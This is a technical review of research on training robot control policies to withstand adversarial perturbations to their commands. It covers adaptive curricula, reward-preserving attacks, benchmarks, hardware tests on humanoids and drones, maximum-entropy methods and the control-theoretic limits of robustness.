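Ayabe and colleagues also derived a condition for raising q safely. If changing q by some amount changes the expected return by at most L times that amount, and a round of training has just improved the return by ΔJ, then raising q by up to ΔJ/L leaves the expected return at least as high as before that round. With ΔJ = 3 and L = 50, for example, q can rise by 0.06. A linear schedule can violate the condition late in training, because q keeps rising at the same rate after the improvements have become small. But nobody knows L in advance, and Ayabe and colleagues had to tune η for each task, from 1.0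 for Hopper down to 0.3 for Ant.

In the table, a random policy would score 0 and an expert 100. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then the score with newly generated harmful factors applied at every step.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Fixed q, 1M steps | Linear, 1M | Adaptive, 1M | Linear, 3M | Adaptive, 3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111.1 → 13.7 | 84.3 → 83.5 | 95.1 → 30.7 | 100.2 → 87.9 | 76.5 → 79.1 | 97.5 → 81.5 |
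| HalfCheetah | 96.6 → 12.1 | 89.7 → 55.3 | 91.7 → 58.7 | 89.0 → 63.4 | 88.7 → 76.4 | 93.0 → 75.1 |
| Ant | 119.9 → −21.0 | 130.0 → 91.6 | 125.0 → 84.6 | 124.8 → 98.2 | 123.7 → 117.7 | 130.8 → 118.5 |

After one million steps, the adaptive rule gave the highest score under attack on all three tasks, though it led the fixed rule by only 4 to 8 points. The linear schedule did poorly on Hopper at that stage partly because most of its attacks come later in training. After three million steps, the two curricula were about equally robust, and the adaptive one had better nominal performance.

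Ayabe and colleagues attribute this difference to the store of past steps from which TD3 learns. As q rises on the linear schedule, attacked steps fill the store and the policy gets less practice in normal conditions. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* raises the same concern for observation attacks. The paper used an adversary at every step on HalfCheetah because training there rarely collapses, but it calls for adaptive balancing on other tasks.

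The largest gap in scores without an attack, 21 points on Hopper, may depend on when training stopped. The adaptive policy's score fell from 100.2 to 75.0 between one and two million steps, then recovered to 97.5. The linear schedule was ahead at two million steps, with 86.8.

The starting policy mattered more than the schedule. On Ant, a policy trained under attack from scratch scored 24.0 under attack and 34.4 without one, far below the fine-tuned policies. Lee and colleagues had also succeeded only by fine-tuning trained controllers. But Ayabe and colleagues' fine-tuned policies had also learned from expert recordings, so attacking too early may not explain the whole gap.

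### Strength chosen state by state

A curriculum applies the same attack strength everywhere at a given stage of training. Schott and three co-authors argue in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) that this is too crude, giving the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover even from large perturbations in open terrain, but the same perturbations can make the bridge practically impossible to cross, however long the agent trains.

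What the agent should learn depends on whether there is a route other than the bridge. If a detour reduces the reward only slightly, the agent should take it, and training with attacks near the approach to the bridge can teach it to do so. If the agent has to cross, attacks on the bridge must be weak enough that some policy can still get it across.

The proposed rule limits how much value an attack may remove. Let Q_nom be the best return available after an action when nobody attacks, and Q_worst the best return available under the most harmful attack within the budget. An attack is α-reward-preserving for that state and action if a policy adapted to the attack can still earn at least

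Q_worst + α(Q_nom − Q_worst)

Suppose Q_nom is 10, Q_worst is 2 and α is 0.5. An attack must then leave a return of at least 2 + 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 6 attainable, so the adversary may lower the best attainable return to 7 but not to 5. With α = 0 the adversary can use its whole budget, and with α = 1 it cannot lower the best attainable return at all.

The condition concerns the reward that the best adapted policy could earn under the attack. The current policy may earn much less. For example, if it earns only 3 under an attack that leaves 6 attainable, it can gain 3 by learning to handle the attack.

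α also determines when the agent should prefer a safer route. The threshold can be rewritten as αQ_nom + (1 − α)Q_worst, the same kind of weighted sum that OA-TD3 forms with ω. If the adversary lowers every route's value to its threshold, a low α favours the safer route, as a low ω favours the safer command.

This incentive disappears if the budget is so large that the worst attack destroys all value everywhere. Suppose a bridge has a nominal value of 10 and a detour 8, and both have a worst-case value of 0. The thresholds at α = 0.5 are then 5 and 4, so the bridge is still better, and the best policy under attack is the same as the best policy without one. Training can still teach the agent to recover from disturbances, but not to avoid risky routes.

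The paper illustrates the rule in a small grid world whose dynamics the adversary can change. The agent has to reach a goal without entering squares that deduct a point and end the episode. With ordinary worst-case planning, the agent was so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, but it reached the goal with the reward-preserving version at α = 0.3.

For neural networks, nobody can compute the best adapted policy at every step. The deep version therefore uses a slowly updated copy of the policy being trained, and separates the direction of an attack from its magnitude. Any existing gradient attack can supply the direction. To choose the magnitude, the program does the following at each step:

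1. A critic trained on constant magnitudes estimates the return with no attack and with an attack of the maximum magnitude throughout. The program combines the two estimates into a threshold, as above.
2. A second critic takes the magnitude as an input. It estimates the return if the current attack has that magnitude and later attacks follow the reward-preserving rule.
3. The program tries 40 magnitudes, each three quarters of the one before, and keeps the largest whose estimated return meets the threshold.
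4. It draws the actual magnitude at random from an exponential distribution with 99 per cent of its probability below that limit.

Step 4 gives the second critic data on many magnitudes. It also makes most attacks much weaker than the rule allows, because the average of this distribution is about 22 per cent of the limit.

All the experiments with neural networks used HalfCheetah and attacks on observations. Schott and co-authors took a SAC policy trained for 20 million steps and fine-tuned it under attack for another 30 million, with three seeds per setting. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best.

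Policies trained against attacks of a single magnitude withstood attacks of that magnitude but did worse against much weaker or stronger ones. Policies trained with magnitudes drawn uniformly at random withstood a wider range. In the main test, the reward-preserving policy with α = 0.6 earned more reward than all of these policies, both without an attack and under every attack tried. Under other kinds of observation attack, a policy trained at a single magnitude sometimes did slightly better than the reward-preserving policy at that magnitude.

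These results don't show that choosing the strength state by state caused the improvement. The reward-preserving method also draws many small perturbations and a few large ones, whereas a uniform draw produces small and large ones equally often. A fair control would draw from the same exponential distribution regardless of the state.

It is also unknown whether the method works for action attacks. The definition covers them because they are a special case of changed dynamics. The paper gives an algorithm for attacks on the dynamics that can use the agent's chosen action, but leaves experiments with such attacks to future work. The policy still sees the true state under an action attack, so the magnitudes that leave a task solvable could be quite different.

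### Limits on how fast a perturbation can change

The methods so far let the perturbation reverse direction from one step to the next, which many physical disturbances can't do. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, give the example of wind, which rarely blows hard from one side at one moment and from the opposite side at the next. Several of them had earlier developed the worst-case value method for observation attacks. Here they add a second limit to the usual budget:

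‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

They usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε. If ε is 0.2 and ε̄ is 0.04, an adversary pushing one command by 0.2 needs ten steps to switch to pushing it by −0.2. The limit ε̄ has no effect once it reaches 2ε, because two permitted perturbations can differ by at most 2ε.

A limit of this kind changes what a good controller should do. If the controller for the cart that has to stay at position 0 stores its last command, it can compare that command with the cart's movement to calculate the last push, then subtract that push from the next command. If pushes change by at most 0.04 per step, the remaining error is at most 0.04. An unrestricted attacker could switch from 0.2 to −0.2, and the same correction would then leave an error of 0.4.

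Liang and colleagues call their training method GRAD. It keeps a growing collection of agents and another of adversaries, and repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the return for every pairing of an agent with an adversary.
2. Find the equilibrium mixture for each side, meaning how often it should use each of its policies.
3. Train a new agent against adversaries drawn from their mixture, and add it to the collection.
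4. Train a new adversary against agents drawn from their mixture, and add it too.

An agent trained this way has to cope with old adversaries as well as the latest one. The proof that GRAD approaches an equilibrium covers only tasks of limited length with a finite set of actions, which excludes the MuJoCo tasks. GRAD also includes a curriculum in which both ε and ε̄ rise from zero to their full values over the first half of training.

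For the action-attack tests, Liang and colleagues trained new adversaries against each finished policy, both with and without the limit on change. This is a stricter test than the changes in mass and friction used for A2P. They compared GRAD with PR-MDP, NR-MDP and their own earlier worst-case method on five MuJoCo tasks and reported the median of ten training runs. On Humanoid, GRAD beat the alternatives by 17 per cent under unrestricted attacks and by 40 per cent under temporally coupled ones.

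The 17 per cent figure is more informative because GRAD had trained against temporally coupled action attacks, which could explain part of its larger lead against them. GRAD also takes a lot of compute to train, about 20 hours on one V100 graphics processor for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and about 40 hours for Ant and Humanoid.

The results on observation attacks show that testing a defence with a learned adversary can overstate the policy's robustness. Against the earlier worst-case method, attacks did more harm with a tight limit on change than with a loose one. The best possible attacks would do at least as much harm under the loose limit, because it permits everything that the tight one does. The adversaries with more freedom must therefore have missed more harmful attacks that were available to them. Liang and colleagues explain that the tighter limit gives the adversary fewer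 options to search.

### What the designer still has to choose

Each method replaces one fixed setting with a rule that has settings of its own.

| Method | What varies during training | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|
| A2P | The adversary's share of control | Initial share, β and c |
| Adaptive curriculum | How often the attack occurs | Perturbation size, initial q, smoothing and η |
| Reward-preserving attacks | Magnitude in each state | α, the maximum magnitude and the spread of the random draw |
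| GRAD | Both limits, during the first half of training | Final values of ε and ε̄, and the length of the increase |

Some of these settings may be easier to choose than a fixed attack strength. An α of 0.6 means the same thing on every task, unlike a torque perturbation of 0.2. But Schott and co-authors chose 0.6 after a search on HalfCheetah alone, and no one has confirmed that choice on another task.

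The ratio score in *Taming the Adversary* removes one more setting, the penalty on large disturbances, though the designer still had to set the range of forces used in training. The adversary applies forces instead of altering actions. On a double pendulum, the resulting controller had the lowest cost of the methods compared at every force tested, including one beyond the training range. Its advantage was smaller on a single pendulum, where a fall does not end the episode.

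The maximum attack strength depends on the actuators and on how large a change an attacker could make unnoticed, so the designer has to set it outside the training process. The designer also has to decide how much performance under normal conditions to give up for robustness. Ayabe and colleagues tuned their adaptive rule for the best average score over normal conditions, random perturbations and harmful perturbations, which gives normal conditions a weight of one third. That may be far too low for a robot that is almost never attacked.

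## Whether protection carries over to other disturbances and to real robots

A robot that nobody attacks still has to cope with gusts, worn gears and floors that its simulator modelled badly. If action-adversarial training also helped with these, the resulting loss of nominal performance would be easier to justify. Protection might carry over to attacks not used in training, to random disturbances, or to errors in the simulator's physics. Each of these needs a separate test because a policy can handle one and fail on another.

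### What a sound test requires

Training changes where a policy is weak, so replaying the old attack mostly tests weaknesses that training has fixed. A tester should freeze the hardened policy and optimise a new attack against it, with as much effort as went into attacking the original policy. At least one attack should also work differently from the one used in training, because similar attacks can miss the same weakness.

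Suppose a standard policy scores 20 under attack A and 60 under attack B, and a hardened policy scores 70 under A and 25 under B. The worst known score has risen only from 20 to 25, because an attacker would use A against the standard policy and B against the hardened one. Testing under A alone would show a gain of 50 points.

Testing with random disturbances doesn't require a search, but the tester has to state their distribution and average the results over many episodes. How long the disturbances last matters as much as their size, because noise redrawn at every step largely cancels out, while a weak motor stays weak for the whole episode. The natural comparison is a policy trained with random perturbations of the same size, as in Nie and colleagues' tests.

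Tests of robustness to errors in the simulator's physics should include effects that training left out, preferably ones that the training simulator could not represent, such as springy joints. Testing in a second simulator helps, but only hardware tests can show whether the protection carries over to real robots. Repeated trials with one policy show how reliable that policy is, but attributing the result to the training method requires several independently trained policies and a baseline with the same total training.

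### Two benchmarks

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty tasks in which users can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment. The disturbance can occur at every step, once per episode or at chosen intervals. Gaussian and uniform noise are the default options for actions, and users can also supply any algorithm as an adversary.

The published action tests use only random noise, and Gu and colleagues present the results mainly as learning curves:

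| Algorithm | Task | Result with noisy actions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | HalfCheetah | Return fell as the noise grew, and fell faster if training had not included it |
| SAC | HalfCheetah | Return fell |
| CRPO | Walker2d | Performance degraded quickly |
| PCRPO | Walker2d | Performance was better with noise than without |
| MAPPO | HalfCheetah controlled by two agents | Performance fell, but less if the noise affected only some of the agents |
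| IPPO | HalfCheetah controlled by two agents | Performance fell |

CRPO and PCRPO are algorithms also designed to keep a safety cost low, and MAPPO and IPPO are multi-agent versions of PPO. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 on HalfCheetah and 0.15 or 0.3 on Walker2d. PCRPO's improvement may be another case of noise helping exploration.

These tests provide little evidence about whether protection carries over. The noise was either present in both training and testing, or applied to a standard policy only in testing. No policy made robust to one action disturbance was tested against another. The benchmark's only intelligent adversary is a large language model that reads the state and reward and falsifies observations. The algorithms designed for robustness were tested only against changes to the environment.

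*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of attacks and defences on Lunar Lander and a driving task, none involving actions. The attacks alter observations, and the defences process those observations before the policy receives them. Some defences did more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop, while averaging the last three observations consistently worked well. Averaging would probably be a poor defence against an action attack, because the observations are then correct and averaging them delays the evidence that something has pushed the machine off course.

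### Controllers trained from recordings

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only from recorded data. In *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (December 2024, revised July 2025), Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues tested whether such policies tolerate altered commands.

The perturbations, which the group later used for fine-tuning, multiply each joint's command by a factor that stays fixed for the episode. The random test drew these factors uniformly. The adversarial test ran a new search for each trained policy, using differential evolution to find the most harmful factors.

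Each row of the table averages the results of three algorithms. BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL learned from recordings, and PPO, SAC and TD3 learned by interacting with the simulator. "Expert" recordings come from a well-trained policy and "medium" ones from a less trained policy.

| Task | Source of training data | No perturbation | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Expert recordings | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
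| Hopper | Medium recordings | 1,733 | 1,389 | 649 |
| Hopper | Interaction | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | Expert recordings | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium recordings | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 |
| HalfCheetah | Interaction | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Expert recordings | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Medium recordings | 3,980 | 3,247 | 1,711 |
| Ant | Interaction | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

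Tolerance of random perturbations did not reliably predict tolerance of adversarial ones. On HalfCheetah, policies trained on expert recordings kept 72 per cent of their return under random perturbations but less than 6 per cent under adversarial ones. Policies trained by interacting with the environment kept 83 and 58 per cent, respectively.

Ayabe and colleagues attribute the weakness to narrow data. An expert rarely strays from its usual motion, so its recordings don't show how to recover. The medium recordings cover more states and actions. The medium policies may also be sturdier because they run more slowly. That would fit PPO's result on HalfCheetah, where it was the slowest of the three policies trained by interaction and lost only 12 per cent of its return under attack.

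The group then tried a form of action-adversarial training that needs little computation, altering the recorded commands and training on the result. They weakened the perturbation on Ant by limiting its factors to between 0.7 and 1.3, as on the other two tasks. Random alterations changed the average return under attack from 376 to 444 on Hopper, from 595 to 437 on HalfCheetah and from 1,689 to 2,036 on Ant. Adversarial alterations lowered it to 333, 21 and 233, respectively. They also sharply reduced nominal performance, which fell from 10,814 to 857 on HalfCheetah.

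The method failed because it changed the commands but kept the original rewards and next states. Suppose the expert commanded 0.5 and the attack multiplies commands by 0.7. The altered recording then pairs a command of 0.35 with the movement that 0.5 produced. A policy that imitates it commands 0.35, and under the same attack the motor receives only about 0.25. The policy would have to command about 0.71 for the motor to receive 0.5.

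This arithmetic is an inference, but it may explain why policies trained on adversarially altered recordings unexpectedly scored higher with random factors than with none on all three tasks. On HalfCheetah, they scored 1,805 with random factors and 857 without. A random factor may sometimes cancel part of the error that the policy learned from the recordings.

Fine-tuning in a simulator avoids the problem because the policy trains on the effects of its altered commands. Ayabe and colleagues later tried this and found that robustness was strongest when the fine-tuning and test conditions matched, so some of the protection was specific to the kind of perturbation used in training.

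### A humanoid trained against selective attacks

In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training on a real robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 joints. One policy walks over uneven ground using a laser-based height map, and another tracks whole-body movements such as dancing. Both output target joint positions, which a simple feedback controller converts to torques.

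The adversary is a second network. It can alter the sensor readings, the height map (in the walking task), the policy's commands, the feedback controller's gains and the joint torques. It also decides at each step whether to attack at all, and it maximises

(instability over the episode) − λ · (number of attacked steps)

where instability includes falls, tilting, fast rotation and vertical motion, and λ is the price of one attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversary that attacks constantly wastes effort on stable postures and teaches the policy to be cautious all the time. Their adversary learned to leave the robot alone on flat ground and to strike as it approached stairs.

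Training starts from a working motion policy and a new adversary, which take turns learning with PPO. The adversary has its own reward for destabilising the robot and also tries to lower the motion policy's return, so the game, unlike RARL's, is not zero-sum.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues used domain randomisation, which trains a policy while randomly varying the simulation. It covered the same quantities as the adversary, within the same limits. The success rates in simulation were:

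| Perturbation in the test | Trained without perturbations | Trained with random perturbations | Trained against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Selective attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |

Random training gave no protection against the selective attack, while adversarial training also protected against random perturbations. The 95.7 per cent figure is harder to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they trained a new adversary against the finished policy. If they reused the adversary from training, the figure shows only that the policy had learned to withstand that adversary.

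As the attack penalty λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1, the adversary attacked less often and the motion policy improved. Between 0.1 and 10, attacks became so rare that the policy learned less from them. In tests without perturbations, policies trained against a constant attacker did worse than those trained with random perturbations. Training against a selective attacker reduced performance less than training against a constant one.

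On the real robot, Zhang and colleagues ran 20 trials on each terrain:

| Terrain | Trained with random perturbations | Trained against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Over all 100 trials, the success rate rose from 64 to 90 per cent, a difference too large to be explained by chance in individual trials. In a 48-second dance, the robot trained with random perturbations lost its balance after 26 seconds, while the one trained against the adversary completed the dance.

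This is good evidence that adversarial training can carry over to real terrain, but it doesn't show that the altered commands were responsible, because the adversary also changed sensor readings, gains and torques, and the experiments did not separate the effects of these changes. The hardware tests had no attacker, so they measured tolerance of real terrain and simulator errors rather than resistance to attack.

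### Random functions in place of an adversary

There is a mathematical reason to expect perturbed commands to help with errors in physics. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, show that changing a simulator's parameters has the same effect as adding a torque that depends on the robot's state. Take a single joint whose inertia is 1 in the simulator and 1.2 in reality. A torque of 1.2 accelerates the real joint by 1. The simulator gives the same acceleration if it subtracts 0.2 from that torque. In general, the extra torque is

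−(real inertia − simulated inertia) × acceleration

Friction, gravity and contact errors lead to similar terms. Pinto and colleagues had made the same argument informally in 2017.

Randomising parameters produces only the extra torques that the simulator's equations allow. To get a wider variety, Cha and colleagues generate the torques with a small neural network that takes the simulated state as input. They draw its weights at random at the start of each episode and never train it. The extra torque can reach 50 newton-metres at a joint. The network also outputs a force of up to 80 newtons on the robot's base, because no combination of joint torques can reproduce every error in the motion of a free-standing body. Half of the simulated robots train without perturbations so that they learn a proper gait.

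Unlike ordinary noise, these perturbations come from a function that stays fixed throughout an episode. If the function weakens the left knee in a certain posture, it does so every time the robot takes that posture. The errors therefore don't cancel over time, but nobody has chosen them to do harm.

Cha and colleagues compared three training methods on a model of TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg. Two of the methods were domain randomisation and extended random force injection (ERFI), which adds random offsets and noise to the joint torques. The table gives the robot's average speeds in a second simulator when the commanded speed was 0.8 metres per second.

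| Condition | Random parameters | ERFI | Random functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal joints | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Maximum damping and friction | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Springs added to the joints | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

None of the methods trained policies with springs in the joints, so the last row tests whether their protection carries over to a new disturbance. Only the policies trained with random functions kept moving at a useful speed, though they missed the commanded speed by more than half. The policies trained with random parameters were already slow with normal joints, so the springs did not cause all of their deficit.

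On soft, rough ground with altered feet, all three policies trained with random parameters fell within six seconds. Two of the three ERFI policies fell within a minute, while all three policies trained with random functions stayed upright.

In another test, 2,048 simulated robots walked for 20 seconds under the parameter ranges used for domain randomisation. Policies trained with random functions had a success rate of 99.7 per cent, against 94.1 per cent for policies trained on those ranges and 82.3 per cent for ERFI. With wider ranges, the rates were 98.4, 89.5 and 77.9 per cent. Training with random functions had included only one of the randomised parameters, the delay before a command takes effect.

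Cha and colleagues also tested several independently trained policies from each method on the real robot. All three methods worked on the laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, every policy trained with random parameters fell, the ERFI policies had mixed results, and every policy trained with random functions made it across.

### A drone trained with the PR-MDP game

In an earlier study, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control* (2021), Deshpande, Minai and Kumar used the PR-MDP game unchanged. They trained a simulated 1.5 kg quadcopter to fly to a point and hover there, using a policy that sets the thrust of each of the four rotors. They compared AR-DDPG, in which the adversary took over on 10 per cent of the steps, with ordinary DDPG.

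Deshpande and colleagues tested the drone at eleven masses, from half to twice the original, combined with eleven probabilities of random noise on its commands, from 0 to 50 per cent. The noise could shift each command by up to 1 in either direction. They ran ten episodes for each of the 121 combinations and averaged the returns. AR-DDPG earned higher returns both when conditions differed from training and when nothing disturbed the drone, though its return still fell as the disturbances grew.

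The mass test resembles an action attack. In this simulator, a command of 0 gives exactly the thrust needed to hover at the original mass. A drone twice as heavy needs another 3.7 newtons from each rotor, which takes a command of about 0.49. At hover, doubling the mass therefore has the same effect as an attack that subtracts about 0.49 from every command.

The noise was meant to represent wind but models it poorly, because a gust lasts much longer than one 0.01-second step. Deshpande and colleagues did not fly a real drone or optimise an attack against the trained policies. Their results support the 2019 finding that policies trained with the PR-MDP tolerate noise and changes in mass better than DDPG policies do, but they don't show that a drone trained this way could withstand malicious software. The researchers suggest using domain randomisation as well.

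### Whether optimised perturbations beat random ones

Zhang and colleagues found that training on optimised perturbations worked better than training on random ones, both in simulation and on hardware. OA-TD3 also did better than noise training in Nie and colleagues' tests, but under the strongest attack nearly all of its advantage came from the gradient projection. In Ayabe and colleagues' offline study, however, policies trained on adversarially altered recordings did worse than those trained on randomly altered ones. That result is weak evidence about training in a simulator, because the recordings did not include the effects of the altered commands.

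Cha and colleagues' results suggest that Zhang and colleagues' random baseline may have been too weak. Random functions did much better than random parameters on TOCABI without any adversary, so the form of a random perturbation can matter a lot. Comparing a selective adversary with random functions of the same size, on the same robot, would show how much of the benefit on real terrain comes from optimisation. The case for optimised training is stronger for protection against an attacker, since the G1 had a success rate of zero after random training.

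### Robustness from random behaviour

Another line of work does without perturbations altogether. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the family to which SAC belongs, rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied:

r₀ + αH₀ + r₁ + αH₁ + …

Here H is the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's choice at each step, and α sets how much the objective rewards it. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) argues that this objective already provides some robustness.

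One example is a robot arm that pushes a puck to a goal. A policy from ordinary training always uses the same route, while a maximum-entropy policy uses many. If someone puts an obstacle on the usual route, the ordinary policy hits it almost every time, but some of the maximum-entropy policy's routes still work.

The theorem gives a floor under the return when an adversary alters the dynamics and the reward function within certain sets:

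worst-case return ≥ exp( J(r̄) + log T )

T is the number of steps and J(r̄) is the maximum-entropy score for a modified reward r̄. Raising that score raises the floor. The modified reward is the logarithm of the original reward, divided by T, plus the entropy of the next state. The logarithm penalizes very small rewards heavily. A reward of 0.01 contributes −4.6 before dividing by T, compared with 0 for a reward of 1, so the policy learns to avoid steps where it could earn almost nothing.

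The guarantee has several limits. It requires positive rewards, which rules out Lunar Lander's usual scoring. It applies to training on the modified reward, which can be hard to compute because it depends on how random the machine's dynamics are. The true worst case may also be far above the guaranteed minimum, so raising that minimum does not necessarily improve the worst case.

Eysenbach and Levine prove that the size of the set of altered dynamics is at least the policy's entropy per step, and they interpret this size as the adversary's budget. But with A possible actions and S possible next states, their measure of change gives unchanged dynamics a value of log(A·S) per step instead of zero. Their formula for the budget is the policy's entropy plus the entropy of the next state, a sum that reaches log(A·S) only if both the action and the next state are completely random. In most tasks,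 then, the set doesn't include the dynamics the policy trained on. This is inferred from the printed definitions, but it means that a policy's entropy can't be converted into the size of an action attack the policy will withstand.

With a large entropy coefficient α, maximum-entropy training tolerated changed masses at least as well as PR-MDP and NR-MDP. Eysenbach and Levine also trained policies with and without maximum entropy to insert a peg in a hole, then searched for the worst shift of the hole for each finished policy. Only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded when the shift was 1.5 or 2 cm, and both failed at larger shifts. A sound test should search separately for each policy, as this one did, but the disturbance moved the hole and did not alter the policy's commands.

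*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) trained policies without noise on a pendulum and on Hopper, then added random noise to their actions during testing. Policies trained with more entropy avoided failures more reliably but earned lower returns, because they stayed away from valuable states where many actions lead to failure. The tests used each policy's most likely action, so the protection did not depend on random behaviour after training.

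More entropy does not always make a policy more robust. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested PPO policies with noisy observations on two chaotic systems. Robustness kept improving with entropy on one system but began to decline beyond a certain level on the other. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies policies that spread their visits over many states instead of varying their actions. It links this to robustness against disturbances confined to one area, such as a blocked path. Compared with varying actions, however, the benefit can depend more on how many test runs are used to evaluate the policy.

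Ayabe and colleagues' offline study perturbed the actions of standard SAC and TD3 policies, using factors optimised against each policy. On Hopper, both kept about 14 per cent of their return. On HalfCheetah, SAC kept 37 per cent and TD3 kept 52 per cent. On Ant, SAC kept 16 per cent and TD3 kept 13 per cent. SAC's entropy bonus therefore gave no consistent advantage. However, the study used a software library's default settings, and Eysenbach and Levine found robustness only with relatively large values of α.

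## Attacks that retraining cannot withstand, and repair of commands at run time

Training changes the commands a policy issues, but not how strong the motors are or how fast the machine falls over. If an attacker can push harder than the motors can push back, the machine falls whatever its policy has learned. It can survive such an attack only if it has other motors or if something repairs the altered command before it reaches the motors.

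### The states a controller can hold

Consider a machine whose state x is a single number, such as the tilt of a pole, with 0 as the upright position:

x′ = 1.2x + u + d

Without a command or an attack, x grows by 20 per cent per step. The controller's command u lies between −1 and 1, and the attack d lies between −b and b. The controller observes x but has to set u before it observes d.

Suppose the controller has to keep x between −c and c. The hardest positions are the two ends. At x = c, the best command is −1 and the worst attack is b, so the next state is within the limit only if

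1.2c − 1 + b ≤ c, or c ≤ (1 − b) / 0.2

The limit c must also be at least b, because even at x = 0 the attack can push the next state at least b away from zero, whatever the command. Both conditions can hold only if b is at most 1/1.2, or about 0.83. In that case, a policy that commands −1.2x, cut off at −1 and 1, achieves the largest possible limit.

| Attack budget b | Largest distance from 0 that the controller can hold |
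|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 |
| Above 0.83 | None |

At b = 0.5, the controller can guarantee a net push of only 0.5 in either direction. This remainder, 1 − b, is its control authority. If x starts at 2.6, the best command still leaves it at 2.62 after one step, and the excess over 2.5 grows by 20 per cent per step. The controller cannot stop this growth, even though each attack is half as strong as the controller's strongest command.

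A controller that knew d before choosing u could do slightly better by cancelling each push exactly. At b = 1, it could still hold the machine at 0, but nowhere else.

Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, derived a rule for linear systems with many state variables. Suppose a machine's deviation in some direction grows by a factor λ per step. Once the attack's strength in that direction exceeds the controller's strength divided by λ, no policy can keep the machine within any bounded region, even if the operator has detected the attack. The attacker only has to keep pushing at full strength in the direction the machine has already deviated. The rule gives a sufficient condition, so a weaker attack may also succeed.

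Machines that settle by themselves are much harder to defeat. If the factor in the example is 0.8 instead of 1.2, the controller can keep x within 5 of zero against pushes of up to 2, twice as strong as its own largest command.

### What training can gain

A policy can work well without attacks and still fall far short of these limits. Suppose a policy commands −0.3x, cut off at −1 and 1. Without an attack, it brings x back to 0 from anywhere closer than 5. But pushes of 0.5 can move x from 0 past 2.5 in seven steps, and no policy can then bring it back while the attack lasts. Under the same pushes, if x starts at 0, the stronger policy, which commands −1.2x, keeps it within 0.5 of 0.

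Action-adversarial training can turn the first policy into something like the second. It can approach the limit of 2.5 but cannot raise it. Raising the limit requires changing the machine or the attack. Motors with a range of −1.5 to 1.5 would bring it back to 5, as would blocking the attack.

The same limit may explain some of the losses that remain after training. Nie and colleagues' OA-TD3 policies lost about three quarters of their return on three walking and running tasks under the strongest attack. A better policy might have avoided much of this loss, or the attack might have left too little control authority for any policy to do well. The linear formula can't show which is true for a jointed robot that makes and breaks contact with the ground.

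Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2019), in *Actuation attacks on constrained linear systems*, modelled shared control by giving the attacker a share α of the command range and the controller the rest, as an NR-MDP does. An unstable machine cannot be defended once α exceeds 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is its fastest growth factor per step. Since ρ is above 1 for any unstable machine, the attacker always needs less than half of the range, and in the example about 45 per cent is enough. At α = 0.1, the value Tessler and colleagues chose, the controller can still hold states up to 4.

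### Full takeover and spare actuators

A controller's command still has some influence on what the machine does under a bounded perturbation, but it has none while an attacker is replacing it entirely.

A PR-MDP allows such takeovers on randomly chosen steps. In the example, four full-strength takeovers in a row move x from 0 to 1, 2.2, 3.64 and then 5.37. Once x is beyond 5, the controller can't recover even if the attacks stop. If the adversary takes over each step with probability 0.1, the chance that it takes over four given steps in a row is one in 10,000, so such a run will almost certainly occur if the machine operates for long enough. Training in a PR-MDP can therefore improve the average return, but it can't guarantee that an unstable machine stays upright.

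Spare actuators can preserve some control authority during a lasting takeover. In *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, Bouvier and Ornik (2022) studied machines in which some actuators can produce any output in their range. Their motivating case was the International Space Station, which lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes after a software failure fired the thrusters of its newly docked Nauka module. Other thrusters counteracted them until Nauka ran out of fuel.

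Suppose three identical actuators drive the example machine, each with a range of −1 to 1. Together they can hold states up to 15. If an attacker takes over one of them, the other two can cancel its push and have 1 unit left, enough to hold states up to 5. With two actuators and one takeover, the remaining actuator has nothing left after canceling the push, so the controller can at best hold the machine at exactly 0, and only if it can measure the hijacked actuator's output before it responds.

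Bouvier and Ornik assume such measurements. *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (2021) contrasts this setting with classical robust control, where the disturbances are small and the controller can't observe them. A neural-network policy would also need these measurements as inputs to make full use of the spare actuators.

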